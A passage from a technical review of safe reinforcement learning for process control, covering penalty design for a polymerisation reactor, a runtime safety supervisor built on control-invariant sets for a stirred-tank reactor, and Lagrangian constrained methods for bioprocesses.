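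The controller has to calculate T_ad because no thermometer can measure it. The calculation uses an estimate of the monomer content and an assumed heat of reaction, which do-mpc treats as uncertain by 30% either way. If the true heat is 30% higher than assumed, a reactor with 10% monomer would reach almost 115 °C after a cooling failure, while the calculation would still give 109 °C.

The example controller in do-mpc sets a hard bound on the adiabatic temperature but only penalises exceeding the upper limit on reactor temperature, with a weight of 10,000. Brandner and Lucia's reward penalises both kinds of violation heavily. They also count all violations together in their figures, so a batch slightly too warm for good polymer is counted the same way as one with too much monomer in the vessel.

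### Three shapes of penalty

Brandner and Lucia tried three rewards: one for product mass, one for a short batch and a hybrid of the two. A batch ends when 99% of the monomer has reacted. Each reward also penalises violations, large steps in the inputs and the gap between the reactor temperature and its setpoint.

A violation penalty can take several shapes. Let z be the number of degrees above the limit, or zero if the temperature is below it. An *indicator* penalty subtracts a fixed amount P whenever z is positive. A *linear* penalty subtracts λz and a *quadratic* one λz², where λ is the weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every degree above the limit earns 2 extra units of reward. The net gain from exceeding the limit is then:

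| Degrees above the limit | Indicator, P = 10 | Linear, λ = 3 | Quadratic, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | −9.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 1 | −8 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | +2 | −6 | −96 |

The indicator penalty is the same for any violation, so a large violation can increase the total reward when a small one does not. The algorithm also cannot learn from the penalty that exceeding the limit by 1 degree is better than exceeding it by 6. This form does suit events that either happen or do not, such as a vessel bursting. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) uses it in another simulated polymerisation reactor, with a flat deduction of 1,000 for a state that represents runaway.

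The linear penalty removes the incentive to exceed the limit once λ is greater than the 2 units gained per degree. The quadratic penalty is large for large violations but almost flat near the limit, so a small violation always increases the total reward. The overshoot that maximises reward is 1/λ, which is ⅓ of a degree at λ = 3 and about 0.03 of a degree at λ = 30. *CSPO* (2026) states the general result that a smooth penalty such as the quadratic typically reproduces the constrained problem exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, whereas some penalties with a kink can do so at a finite weight.

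Requirements that apply only at the end of a batch need another adjustment, because a penalty imposed only then would arrive hours after the mistake. *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling* (2025) applies a quadratic penalty from a chosen time before the batch ends, early enough for the policy to respond.

### What the weight has to be

Suppose that running a reactor hotter earns 5 more reward units per batch and raises the chance of a violation from 0 to 0.4%. A penalty of 1,000 sounds severe, but its average cost is only 0.004 × 1,000 = 4 units per batch. The hotter setting is still 1 unit better, and an algorithm that maximises average reward will correctly choose it. The preference reverses only when

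P > (extra reward)/(extra probability of violation) = 5/0.004 = 1,250

If the extra probability is 0.04%, the penalty must exceed 12,500. The penalty must therefore be larger for rarer accidents. A plant that would accept no more than one runaway in 100,000 batches in exchange for the same 5 units needs a penalty of 500,000.

The designer rarely knows the probability in advance, and it changes as the policy learns. Bloor and colleagues warn that suitable weights are hard to find and that a penalty does not guarantee strict compliance. Published advice on choosing the weight is imprecise. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) recommends matching it to the scales of the reward and the constraint, while *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) leaves its penalty parameters to the user and recommends large values.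 A *learned multiplier* avoids a fixed weight by raising it during training while violations exceed a threshold. This constrains the average and not each step, as *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) points out.

The effect of a penalty also depends on the unit of time, so the same nominal weight can be severe in one program and negligible in another. Brandner and Lucia describe the penalty for a violation as high but give no number, and they multiply the reward at each sample by the length of the time step. With time in hours, a penalty of 1,000 for a violation that lasts one 30-second sample subtracts only 8.3.

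Many simulators stop a run when the process crosses a limit, which can let a controller score better by crossing it. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 unit per minute to encourage short batches. A normal batch of 180 minutes scores −180, while a reactor that explodes after 10 minutes scores −10. The explosion needs a penalty of more than 170 to score worse than the normal batch. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a related effect in a robot, where a higher chance of termination also shrinks the other penalties. The remedy was to make every reward term non-negative, so that ending a run early could only lose points.

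### Why not a million

Choosing an enormous weight because the probability of a violation is unknown makes learning harder. With a penalty of 100,000 and the same 0.4% risk, the hotter setting loses an average of 395 units per batch. But a sample of 100 batches has a 67% chance of containing no violation, in which case the hotter setting looks 5 units better. With one violation in the sample, it looks 995 units worse. No sample of 100 batches gives an estimate near the true value, so the policy may drift towards the risky setting for a long time and then change abruptly. *CSPO* lists this increased variance and overly conservative policies as drawbacks of large weights.

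The second problem comes from small risks that remain even in good operation. If a slower feed cuts the chance of a violation from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a penalty of 1,000,000 makes that change worth 90 units per batch, so training will favour it even if it loses almost 90 units of production. If production from a whole batch is worth only 50 units, the best policy may be to feed no monomer at all. In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), a policy trained with ten times the reference penalty weight satisfied the constraint but increased the total number of actions, which it was supposed to minimise.

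### Fourteen settings per batch

The recipe divides the polymerisation into three phases. The feed rate ramps up in the first two, and the remaining monomer reacts in the last. A PID controller with its derivative term switched off compares the reactor temperature with its setpoint and sets targets for the jacket and the heat exchanger. Two faster controllers track these targets.

The policy supplies 14 numbers: the slopes of the two feed ramps, the maximum feed rate, a temperature setpoint and two controller gains for each phase, and the total mass and elapsed time that can end the first and second phases. It chooses them one at a time, based on the current state of the reactor and the values already chosen. Once a phase has all its settings, the simulator runs it to the end and returns the total reward for that phase. An engineer can read the result as a normal recipe, which is difficult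 with a neural network that moves the inputs directly.

Brandner and Lucia trained agents with 96 combinations of algorithm and training settings for each of the three rewards. Almost all the agents reached at least a reasonable policy, and the best ones improved little after 40,000 iterations. They then tested the best agent for each reward from 50 new starting conditions. For comparison, they trained 288 direct agents, which set the reactor's inputs themselves, and ran a fixed recipe and an MPC. The MPC used the exact model of the process and predicted 15 minutes ahead.

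| Controller | Violations per batch | Share of states in violation | Batch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe agents, best for each reward | 0 | 0% | More than 1 hour shorter than the fixed recipe |
| Best direct agent | 6.32 ± 1.97 | 1.54% ± 0.52% | Longer than the fixed recipe |

The MPC was fastest. The MPC and the fixed recipe each averaged at most 0.14 violations per batch, or 0.03% of states. The three recipe agents performed similarly, though the one with the hybrid reward did slightly better.

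Only 58 of the 288 direct agents finished all 50 batches within the five hours allowed, and only two of those 58 broke limits in less than 5% of states. The best agent's figures work out to about 410 samples per batch. If these were 30 seconds apart, as they were for the MPC, the process spent about three minutes of each batch outside a limit.

The difference between the two kinds of agent is large, and the same search over training settings was used for both. The counts of zero violations are less conclusive, because even 50 batches without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of almost 6%. The tests varied the starting conditions, but Brandner and Lucia report none with a different heat of reaction.

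### Three causes of the violations that remain

A penalised policy can still break a limit because the penalty is too low, because the policy has not learned well enough, or because the violation never occurred during training, and each cause needs a different remedy.

If the penalty is too low, more training will not help, because the policy already does what the reward favours. Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, compared several rewards on a simulated penicillin reactor in which the biomass concentration must stay below 3.7 mol per litre. With a penalty factor of 20, the best three of 25 agents had no violations in 100 runs of 150 steps each. Another reward, derived from an expert's preferences between 20-minute stretches of operation, did not mark the limit clearly, and two of the best three agents trained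 with it broke the limit 171 and 283 times. Both scored higher on production, measured without the penalty, than the best agent trained with the factor of 20 (109.2 and 111.5, against 108.9).

Imperfect learning can cause violations even when nothing rewards them. Gerold and colleagues began with a neural network trained to imitate an MPC. The MPC had no violations in the 100 runs, and the network had 3. A method that adjusted the network directly to the expert's preferences brought it closer to the MPC's behaviour, but it violated the limit far more often. Its best three agents had 1,575 to 4,376 violations, the highest count being 29% of all steps. The average excess was only about 0.02 mol per litre, because the policy settled just above the limit. The most productive biomass concentration lies close to the limit, so a small error can keep the process above it for hours. More training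 may reduce the error, and a backoff leaves room for it.

Comparing the learned policy with a known safe controller on the penalised reward helps to tell these two causes apart. If the safe controller scores lower, the penalty is too low. If it scores higher, the algorithm failed to find a better policy that was available. Brandner and Lucia's best direct agent was slower than the fixed recipe and broke the limits more often. The fixed recipe is therefore better on those two measures at any penalty weight, so a higher penalty would probably not have fixed the agent.

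The remaining cause is exploration. A penalty has no effect until the violation has occurred at least once in training. If a violation occurs in 0.4% of batches, it takes about 750 batches to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If it occurs in one batch in 10,000, it takes about 30,000. If each of the 40,000 iterations in the recipe study sets one of the 14 parameters, training covered about 2,900 batches. A hazard that occurs once in 10,000 batches would have had a 75% chance of never appearing, whatever its penalty. Designers can start some simulated batches with a failed pump or too much monomer, but this only covers hazards they already know about.

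Exploration also causes violations. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a study of walking robots, violations seen during learning did not recur when the policy ran again without exploration. This is reassuring for a finished policy, but a policy that learns on a real reactor could still violate limits while it explores.

### The case for penalties

Penalties are a sensible first choice for training in a simulator, where violations harm nobody and the algorithm can commit as many as it needs to learn. They also work with any learning algorithm. The recipe study used two algorithms and the penicillin study used another, none of them specially adapted for constraints. Penalties can apply to any quantity the simulator can calculate, including the adiabatic temperature or a timer on a valve. The trained policy needs no process model or optimisation while the plant runs, which matters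 for processes whose models are too slow for MPC.

Theory offers some support as well. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports that a large enough penalty gives the same solutions as the constrained problem, assuming the algorithm finds the best policy and does not reward randomness. SAC, one of the two algorithms in the recipe study, rewards randomness to encourage exploration. For such algorithms, a large penalty makes unsafe actions very unlikely but does not rule them out.

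The argument is weaker for a real plant, because the penalty applies only during training. If the real reaction gives off more heat than the simulated one, the plant still depends on a filter or a trip.

### How much the recipe protects

The recipe restricts the policy far more than limits on the valves would. A direct agent chooses three inputs at each of about 410 steps, or about 1,200 numbers per batch, whereas a recipe agent chooses only 14. Random exploration is also gentler with a recipe. If the agent tries a setpoint of 91 °C instead of 90 °C, the PID controllers move the reactor there and keep correcting disturbances. A direct agent's random changes to the inputs are made without this correction.

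Brandner and Lucia argue that the recipe and its controllers should be safe within a range of settings that experts have certified. This would guarantee safety if someone had certified every combination of settings in the range. Testing every combination of just a low and a high value for the 14 settings would take 16,384 batches, even with the same starting conditions and cooling water. Certifying each setting separately is not enough, because a fast feed may be safe with strong cooling gains but unsafe with weak ones. A setpoint of 91 °C also does not ensure that the temperature stays below 92 °C.

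PID control offers little protection if its settings do not suit the conditions. *Real-time nonlinear model predictive control framework for event-triggered switching* (2026) compares it with MPC on an industrial batch polymerisation process. The PID controller satisfied the constraints 71.68% of the time under normal conditions and 16.50% in the worst case, while the MPC satisfied them between 89.72% and 99.56% of the time across all scenarios. The recipe agents choose new gains for each phase, which should help, but their reward also penalised violations. Without a test of recipe agents trained with no penalty, we cannot tell how many of the avoided violations were due to the recipe.

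The restriction makes batches somewhat slower. The MPC can revise all three inputs every 30 seconds, whereas the recipe allows only one feed ramp and one temperature setpoint per phase, so it cannot reproduce every profile the MPC might find. For a plant that now uses a fixed recipe, saving more than an hour per batch would probably matter more than the remaining difference from the MPC.

The restriction also limits how the policy can respond to an emergency. If the cooling water warms mid-phase, the PID controllers will signal for more cooling, but the policy cannot reduce the feed until the next phase begins. The first two phases end on total mass, elapsed time or feed rate, not on adiabatic temperature. A separate rule that stops the feed as the calculated adiabatic temperature approaches 109 °C would act at once, whatever settings the policy had chosen.

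## A stirred-tank reactor trained with a penalty and then supervised at runtime

Brandner and Lucia rewarded their agents for production as well as safety, which makes it hard to tell whether a violation was a trade-off for more production or a mistake. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, avoided this ambiguity in their main experiments on a simulated reactor by rewarding the policy only for staying safe. They also computed the reactor's largest control-invariant set and used it to train the policy and then to check each of its actions at runtime. An earlier conference version, *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (2023), covers the same reactor without disturbances.

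### Two states and one coolant temperature

Reactant flows continuously into a stirred tank, where it turns into product and gives off heat, and the mixture flows out at the same rate. A jacket cools the tank. The state consists of the reactant concentration c and the temperature T, and the policy sets the coolant temperature T_c every 6 seconds. With the study's values inserted and time in minutes, the model is

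dc/dt = (1 − c) − k·c

dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209·k·c + 2.09·(T_c − T)

k = 7.2×10¹⁰·e^(−8750/T)

The first term of each equation describes the feed, which arrives at 350 K with 1 mol of reactant per litre. The reaction uses up reactant at the rate k·c and heats the mixture by 209 K for every mol per litre that reacts. The last term of the temperature equation describes the cooling.

The reactor temperature must stay between 345 and 355 K (72 to 82 °C) and the concentration between 0 and 1 mol per litre. The coolant temperature can range from 285 to 315 K. Bo and colleagues call these physical constraints and do not derive them from a hazard study.

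With coolant at 300 K, the model has a steady state at 350 K and 0.5 mol per litre, where the reaction heats the mixture by 105 K per minute and the jacket cools it at the same rate. This steady state is unstable: if the coolant temperature stays fixed, a small deviation doubles about every 15 seconds, so a controller has to keep correcting it.

Whether the controller can keep the temperature within its limits depends on the concentration. At 355 K, even the coldest coolant lowers the temperature only if the concentration is below about 0.51 mol per litre. A reactor at 354 K with 0.7 mol per litre is within every limit, but even with full cooling its temperature rises at 46 K per minute and passes 355 K in less than two seconds. At 345 K, even the warmest coolant stops the temperature from falling only if the concentration is above about 0.40 mol per litre. The control-invariant set is therefore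 a slanted band that covers the whole temperature range but only part of the concentration range, and the hotter the reactor, the less reactant it may contain.

### Drawing the boundary

Bo and colleagues computed the set with a graph algorithm from *Computing robust control invariant sets of constrained nonlinear systems* (2020). Decardi-Nelson and Liu describe the algorithm in detail and apply it to a reactor with the same parameters in *An efficient implementation of graph-based invariant set algorithm* (2022).

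The program divides the permitted range of temperature and concentration into rectangular cells. For each cell, it calculates where the process could be one step later under the allowed coolant temperatures and draws an arrow to every cell the process could reach. If every path of arrows from a cell eventually ends, the process must leave the permitted range from there, so the program deletes the cell. It then splits the remaining cells in half and repeats, which makes the outline of the remaining region more precise each time.

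Most of this work is wasted on cells deep inside the set. Decardi-Nelson and Liu made the program about eight times faster by splitting only the cells at the boundary and their near neighbours. In a separate test, running the calculations in parallel made it about three times faster.

The algorithm approximates the set from outside. It draws an arrow from one cell to another if even one state in the first can reach the second, so the cells that remain may also contain states from which a limit violation is unavoidable. Smaller cells reduce the error, but a controller that relies on the boundary needs an approximation from inside. The 2020 algorithm can produce both kinds, and Bo and colleagues do not specify which one they used.

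They describe the set as a polytope, a shape with straight edges and no dents. Each edge is one inequality, so a program can check almost instantly whether a state is inside. But Decardi-Nelson and Liu warn that the largest control-invariant set of a nonlinear process can have holes or consist of separate pieces. A polytope drawn around such a set would include states from which no controller can keep the process within its limits.

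### Training with the set

Training used the set in three ways. The reward for each step was +10,000 if the next state was inside the set and −1,000 if it was outside. Every simulated run, or episode, started from a random state inside the set. When an action took the process outside, the program returned it to its previous state and let the policy try again. Without this reset, the policy would have learned little from the rest of the episode, since no action can bring the process back into the largest control-invariant set.

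Bo and colleagues trained 20 policies with the same settings, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Each policy trained for 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. Each step lasts 6 seconds, so an episode covers 20 minutes and training one policy covers 139 days of reactor time. They then tested each policy for another 10,000 episodes without any runtime check, counting an episode as a failure if the process left the set at all.

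The policies failed in 8.42% of episodes on average. For comparison, the researchers trained policies with the ordinary limits instead of the set, in the reward, the choice of starting states and the resets. These policies failed in 34.30% of episodes. More training helped both groups:

| Training episodes | Failures, trained with the ordinary limits | Failures, trained with the set |
|---|---|---|
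| 10,000 | 34.30% | 8.42% |
| 20,000 | 25.84% | 8.30% |
| 30,000 | 19.83% | 6.55% |
| 40,000 | 16.56% | 5.52% |
| 50,000 | 14.58% | 4.84% |

Using the set helped more than training on five times as much data. With the ordinary limits, the policy gets the full reward for entering a state from which it can no longer avoid crossing the temperature limit, and it is penalized only when the temperature crosses. Training time also goes into episodes that start from such states. Because the researchers changed the reward, the starting states and the resets together, the experiment does not show which change mattered most.

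### Failures with nothing to gain

The remaining failures must come from imperfect learning, because at every starting state a safe action was available and earned more reward than an unsafe one. Unlike in the polymerisation reactor, the penalty was large enough to outweigh the profit. A heavier penalty would have left the best policy the same, though it might have changed how the policies learned.

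The last failures were probably hard to remove because they barely lowered the average score. A perfect episode earned 2 million points, and one wrong step lost 11,000 of them, or 0.55%. A policy that made one wrong step in 8% of its episodes would therefore average less than 0.05% below the maximum. The reset also made mistakes count for less in training than in the test. In training, a policy that chose a safe action on its second attempt lost only one step's reward, whereas in the test the first wrong action made the whole episode a failure.

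More data would reduce the failures only slowly. Five times as much training cut them by less than half, and if that trend continued, halving the remaining failures would require increasing the training by a further factor of about seven.

Chance also played a large part. The 20 policies trained with the set had failure rates from 0.02% to 13.90%, and eight of them were above 12%. An engineer who trained only one policy could easily get a bad one. Training 20 in a simulator and keeping the best takes only computing time, and the best policy here failed in 2 of its 10,000 test episodes.

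These percentages do not predict performance in a working plant, because the test episodes started all over the set, including close to its edge, where a single wrong action can take the reactor out of it. Bo and colleagues show two episodes in which the policy brought the reactor from different starting states to the same steady state, and a reactor that stays near such a state would seldom be so close to the edge. The failures would matter most after a start-up or a large upset, which is also when operators most need the controller.

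### The Safety Supervisor

Since training alone did not make the policy safe, Bo and colleagues put a program between the policy and the reactor, which they call the Safety Supervisor. Every 6 seconds it goes through these steps:

1. The policy proposes a coolant temperature for the measured state.
2. The model predicts the state at the next sample.
3. If the predicted state is inside the set, the supervisor sends the action to the reactor.
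4. If it is outside, the supervisor retrains the policy on the predicted failure and asks for a new action at the same state.
5. If the policy still has no safe action after a fixed number of updates, the supervisor takes one from a backup table.

Suppose the reactor is at 354 K with 0.5 mol per litre. The equations give these predictions for two possible actions:

| Proposed coolant temperature | Reactor after 6 seconds | Decision |
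|---|---|---|
| 305 K | 358 K | Reject and retrain |
| 285 K | 352.5 K | Accept |

The supervisor needs to look only one step ahead because every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the reactor in the set. A supervisor that checked only the 355 K limit would accept an action leading to 354.9 K and 0.6 mol per litre, where no coolant temperature could keep the reactor below the limit.

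During retraining, the policy explores in the model. The reactor receives only actions that have passed the check or come from the table, so the policy can learn from its mistakes without making them on the plant. *Safe Transfer-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) applies the same principle to a policy transferred from one process to a similar one, and keeps data collection and optimisation inside a control-invariant set throughout learning.

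The backup table holds safe actions for states where retraining does not succeed in time. Engineers could fill it by running another controller that is stable but not optimal, or by trying random actions in the model. Some versions of the graph algorithm also find the safe actions for each state while they compute the set. If the number of updates is set to zero, the supervisor becomes an ordinary safety filter with a backup. This is simpler, but the policy never improves, and the actions in the table do not account for production.

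Bo and colleagues tested the supervisor with a policy that had failed in 7.91% of episodes on its own. Under supervision, the reactor stayed inside the set in all 10,000 episodes. This result was almost certain in advance because the simulated reactor and the supervisor's model used the same equations. It shows that the program works as designed, but it is little evidence of how the program would perform on a real reactor, whose behaviour would differ from the model.

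The policy itself also improved. When tested again without the supervisor after the supervised episodes, it failed in only 0.02% of episodes. Ordinary training with five times the data had left an average failure rate of 4.84%. The supervisor probably helped because it trained the policy exactly where it was about to fail and repeated the training until the action was safe. However, this was only one policy, and the supervised episodes may have started from the same 10,000 states as the test. New starting states would probably have given a similar result, because with only two state variables, 10,000 states cover the set densely.

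The researchers do not report how often the supervisor rejected an action or had to use the table. An engineer would want both numbers, because whenever it rejected an action, the supervisor alone kept the reactor in the set.

### Feed that varies

In a second series of tests, the feed concentration varied at random by up to 0.1 mol per litre and the feed temperature by up to 2 K. Bo and colleagues computed a robust control-invariant set for these bounds, similar in shape to the first set but smaller. Without runtime supervision, policies trained with this set failed in 6.41% of episodes.

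A supervisor that predicts only one next state can now be wrong, because the feed may differ from the prediction. The researchers therefore had it look for the worst disturbance within the bounds:

J = max over w of the largest entry of (A·x(w) − b)

Here w is the disturbance and x(w) is the state it would lead to. Each entry of A·x − b corresponds to one edge of the polytope and is positive if the state lies beyond that edge. If J is zero or less, no permitted disturbance can push the process out of the polytope, and the supervisor accepts the action. Otherwise, the supervisor retrains the policy against the worst disturbance it found.

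With this check, the reactor again stayed inside the set in all 10,000 episodes. When the supervisor checked only the undisturbed prediction, the reactor left the set in 28 episodes, or 0.28%.

In those 28 episodes, the process left the robust set, where a safe action exists for every disturbance, but it did not necessarily exceed the temperature limit. It may still have been within the larger ordinary set and have recovered if the feed was favourable. However, the simulated disturbance changed at random every 6 seconds, so warm and cool moments often cancelled out. On a plant, warm feed may last for hours and push the reactor the same way at every step, so the supervisor that ignored disturbances would probably do worse. The worst-case check would still hold as long as the feed stayed within the bounds, because the robust set covers every sequence of disturbances within them.

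The check took 0.2 seconds on average on a desktop computer, well within the 6-second sampling time. Each retraining update needed ten checks, or about 2 seconds, and the researchers conclude that two updates fit between samples.

They ran the check as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation that combines continuous variables with yes-or-no choices. Evaluating four cases and taking the largest result would probably be much faster. The disturbance enters the prediction linearly and each of its two parts has a fixed range, so the worst case always occurs at one of the four combinations of their extreme values.

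### What has to be true for the guarantee

Whenever the process is inside the set, at least one safe action will keep it there at the next sample. If the supervisor always finds such an action, then by induction a process that starts inside the set is inside it at every sample. This guarantee holds for every run, but it does not cover the seconds between samples.

The safety guarantee depends on the set, the model and the backup table, not on how well the policy has learned. If the table is complete, the guarantee would still hold if the supervisor checked random coolant temperatures instead of the policy's. Good training makes interventions rarer and improves production.

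The proof that the supervisor will find a safe action assumes unlimited retraining with continued exploration, so that the policy eventually tries every action. On a plant that needs an answer within 6 seconds, retraining is limited to two updates, so the guarantee depends on the table containing a safe action for every state where retraining might fail. Because temperature and concentration vary continuously, each entry must be safe for a range of nearby states. This is hardest to achieve at the edge of the set, where perhaps only full cooling is safe.

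The proof also assumes that the calculation takes no time. In the example at 354 K, the temperature was rising at more than 30 K per minute with coolant at 305 K. If the reactor keeps its previous coolant setting during 4 seconds of retraining, it can warm by 2 K before the new action arrives, and that action was calculated for the earlier state. An engineer could avoid this by applying the backup action at once and retraining the policy afterwards.

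The study also assumes that the supervisor receives the temperature and concentration without measurement error. Thermometers are fast, but composition analysers often take minutes, so a plant would probably have to estimate the concentration between measurements. At 354 K, an error of 0.05 mol per litre in that estimate changes the predicted heating rate by 14 K per minute, or 1.4 K in one step.

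The bound on the disturbance is the easiest assumption to break without noticing. Suppose deposits on the jacket reduce its heat transfer by 10%. At 355 K with full cooling, the jacket then removes almost 15 K per minute less, which has the same effect as feed arriving 15 K too hot, and the study allowed for only 2 K. The supervisor would continue to accept actions based on a clean jacket, but its proof would no longer apply. Comparing each prediction with the next measurement would reveal the drift, and an alarm on that difference would be easy to add. Engineers would have to update the model and recompute the set to restore the guarantee.

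### Production far from the best

Bo and colleagues also tested whether the method leaves room for economic goals. They replaced the fixed reward inside the set with one that grows as more reactant turns into product, 10,000·(1 − c) per step, and kept the −1,000 for leaving. A third reward added a penalty for temperatures outside 348 to 352 K. Under supervision, all three policies stayed inside the robust set for 500 episodes. The table gives their average economic scores, with the reactant concentration each score corresponds to:

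| Reward used in training | Economic score per episode | Average concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 964,148 | 0.52 mol/L |
| Safety and production | 985,552 | 0.51 mol/L |
| Safety, production and temperature zone | 996,982 | 0.50 mol/L |

The best steady state, calculated without disturbances, is at 354.98 K and 0.41 mol per litre. A reactor that stayed there would score 1.18 million. The policies settled far from it, and an average of 0.50 mol per litre corresponds to steady operation near 350 K, the middle of the permitted range.

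Part of this distance is reasonable, because the best steady state is only 0.02 K below the limit and feed 2 K too warm would raise the temperature by about 0.2 K in one step. A policy that allows for disturbances has to keep the reactor somewhat cooler, though not as cool as 350 K.

Bo and colleagues suggest that the balance between safety and production in the reward made the region near the edge look too risky. Exploration probably explains this. A policy at 0.41 mol per litre earns 900 points more per step than one at 0.50, but loses 6,900 points when it leaves the set. It therefore earns more reward at 0.41 unless it leaves the set in more than 13% of steps. A trained policy with steady actions could stay below that rate. During exploration, however, coolant that is just 0.1 K too warm takes the reactor over the limit within one step, and about half of all random changes make the coolant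 warmer. The policy therefore probably earned less reward at the best operating point during training than it would have farther from the edge.

The policy trained on production alone scored lower on production than the one that also had to stay in a temperature zone. This is another sign of imperfect learning, since the best policy for production alone would score at least as high. The supervisor can't correct such shortcomings, because it rejects unsafe actions but doesn't suggest more profitable ones.

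The reward for the temperature zone also breaks the researchers' own rule that staying inside the set must always score better than leaving it. At 345 K and 0.85 mol per litre, full cooling can still keep the reactor within its limits. The production term there is 1,500 and the zone penalty is 2,700, so staying scores −1,200 while leaving scores −1,000. The supervisor would still stop the reactor from leaving the set, but the retraining would push the policy towards leaving.

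### From two states to a plant

The method requires computing the set, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of state variables. With 128 divisions per variable, two variables give 16,384 cells and six give 4.4 trillion. Decardi-Nelson and Liu (2022), in *Computing control invariant sets of nonlinear systems*, put the practical limit of the standard algorithm at four state variables.

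They got further by splitting the process into overlapping parts. The program computes a set for each part, combines the results and deletes combinations that the full model rules out. For three reactors in series, with six states in total, this took about four hours on a single processor core, which is acceptable because engineers repeat the calculation only when the process changes. But these reactors ran at constant temperature, so the example did not include the heat that makes runaway possible.

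The split also relies on each reactor affecting the next but not the one before it. This is not the case in a plant that recycles unreacted material to the first reactor. It is also not the case in a distillation column, where every tray affects the trays above and below it because vapour rises and liquid runs down.

Two newer approaches avoid computing the full set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a backup policy and simulates it from the current state to check whether it would keep the process safe. The other uses control barrier functions, which researchers have tried on a similar reactor.

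*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) removes the runtime check instead. The designer first builds a small family of feedback controllers, each of which keeps the process inside a chosen set of states, and the policy only selects which one to use at each moment. Any sequence of choices is then safe, even a random one during exploration. The policy for the polymerisation reactor also chose settings for simpler controllers, but here a proof covers every choice. The designer has to find controllers that all keep the process inside the same set, and production is limited to what the best sequence of them can achieve.

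## Bioprocesses controlled under probabilistic constraints

Computing a control-invariant set becomes impractical beyond a handful of state variables. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids that computation, needing only a simulator that can count violations, and it lets the designer decide how many to allow. Two early process-engineering studies tried this on a bioreactor. Because cultures vary from batch to batch, the same settings can keep one batch within its limits and take the next one over them.

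### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The standard formulation, the *constrained Markov decision process*, scores every step twice, with a reward and a separate cost. The cost is typically 1 if the step breaks a limit and 0 if it does not. The algorithm looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the average total reward of a run, J_c is the average total cost, and d is the budget for violations. Most algorithms combine the two goals in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

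L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is never negative. It works like the penalty weight used for the polymerisation reactor, except that the algorithm sets it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

Training alternates between two steps. The policy first improves for the current λ, just as it would with a fixed penalty. The algorithm then estimates J_c from recent runs and changes the price, with a step size η:

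λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d))

Here is an invented example with a budget of 0.1 violations per batch and η = 10:

| Round | Price λ | Violations per batch | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.4 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 0.1 | 17 |
| 5 | 17 | 0 | 16 |
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 15 |

Suppose a penalty weight of 8 would have been enough. The policy took several rounds to respond, and the weight kept rising in the meantime. It now falls by only 1 per round, because violations cannot go below zero, which limits each decrease to η·d. The policy will be too cautious for nine rounds. When the weight drops below 8, the policy responds late again and the violations return.

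When the violation budget is zero, the multiplier can never fall. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, used a zero budget for a simulated heat pump that must keep a house within a temperature range. The multiplier ended at its maximum of 100 in all ten training runs, and violations remained. Some were unavoidable, since the system cannot cool the house and a run may start outside the range. A multiplier stuck at its maximum can therefore mean that no policy meets the budget, rather than that the algorithm is at fault.

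### What an average allows

A budget of 0.1 violations per batch, on average, permits one batch in ten to break the limit once, or one in a hundred to break it at ten steps in a row. It still ensures that at most 10% of batches fail, because every failed batch contains at least one violation. A budget of 0.0001 would likewise limit failures to one batch in 10,000, but the algorithm could hardly learn from it because almost every sample of 100 batches would contain no violations.

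The argument fails if the cost measures degrees above the limit, since many small violations can then fit within the same budget. Discounting also weakens the argument, because with γ = 0.99, a violation 300 steps into a batch counts only 0.05 times as much as one at the start.

### Multipliers that still oscillate

The update adds up all past excesses over the budget. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this makes it a PID controller with only the integral term, which reacts late and overshoots. Adding the proportional and derivative terms helps somewhat. Their method also estimates how the changing policy disturbs the cost, and gradually tightens the budget from the starting level.

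The three updates were compared on simulated robots. With PPO on a racing-car task, the cost was over budget for 81% of training with the ordinary update, 72% with the PID version and 47% with the new method. Results varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. Finished policies violated the limit less often. On a swimming task, the violation rate was 28% with the PID version and 14% with the new method. These are large improvements, but a method that is over budget for almost half of its training is usable only in a simulator.

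A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state, whether the reactor is near runaway or at rest. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a different multiplier for each state, and describes stable training of such networks as an open challenge. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) replace the multiplier with a fixed-weight term that rewards the policy slightly for staying within the constraint limit and turns smoothly into a penalty beyond it. Their proof requires the weight to be at least as large as the optimal multiplier, so the designer again has to guess a value, which learning the multiplier was meant to avoid.

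When training stops also matters. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy for a pendulum violated its limit 8% of the time at its best point in training and 43% of the time at the end. With a runtime override, the violation rate was zero.

### A nuclear plant that follows demand

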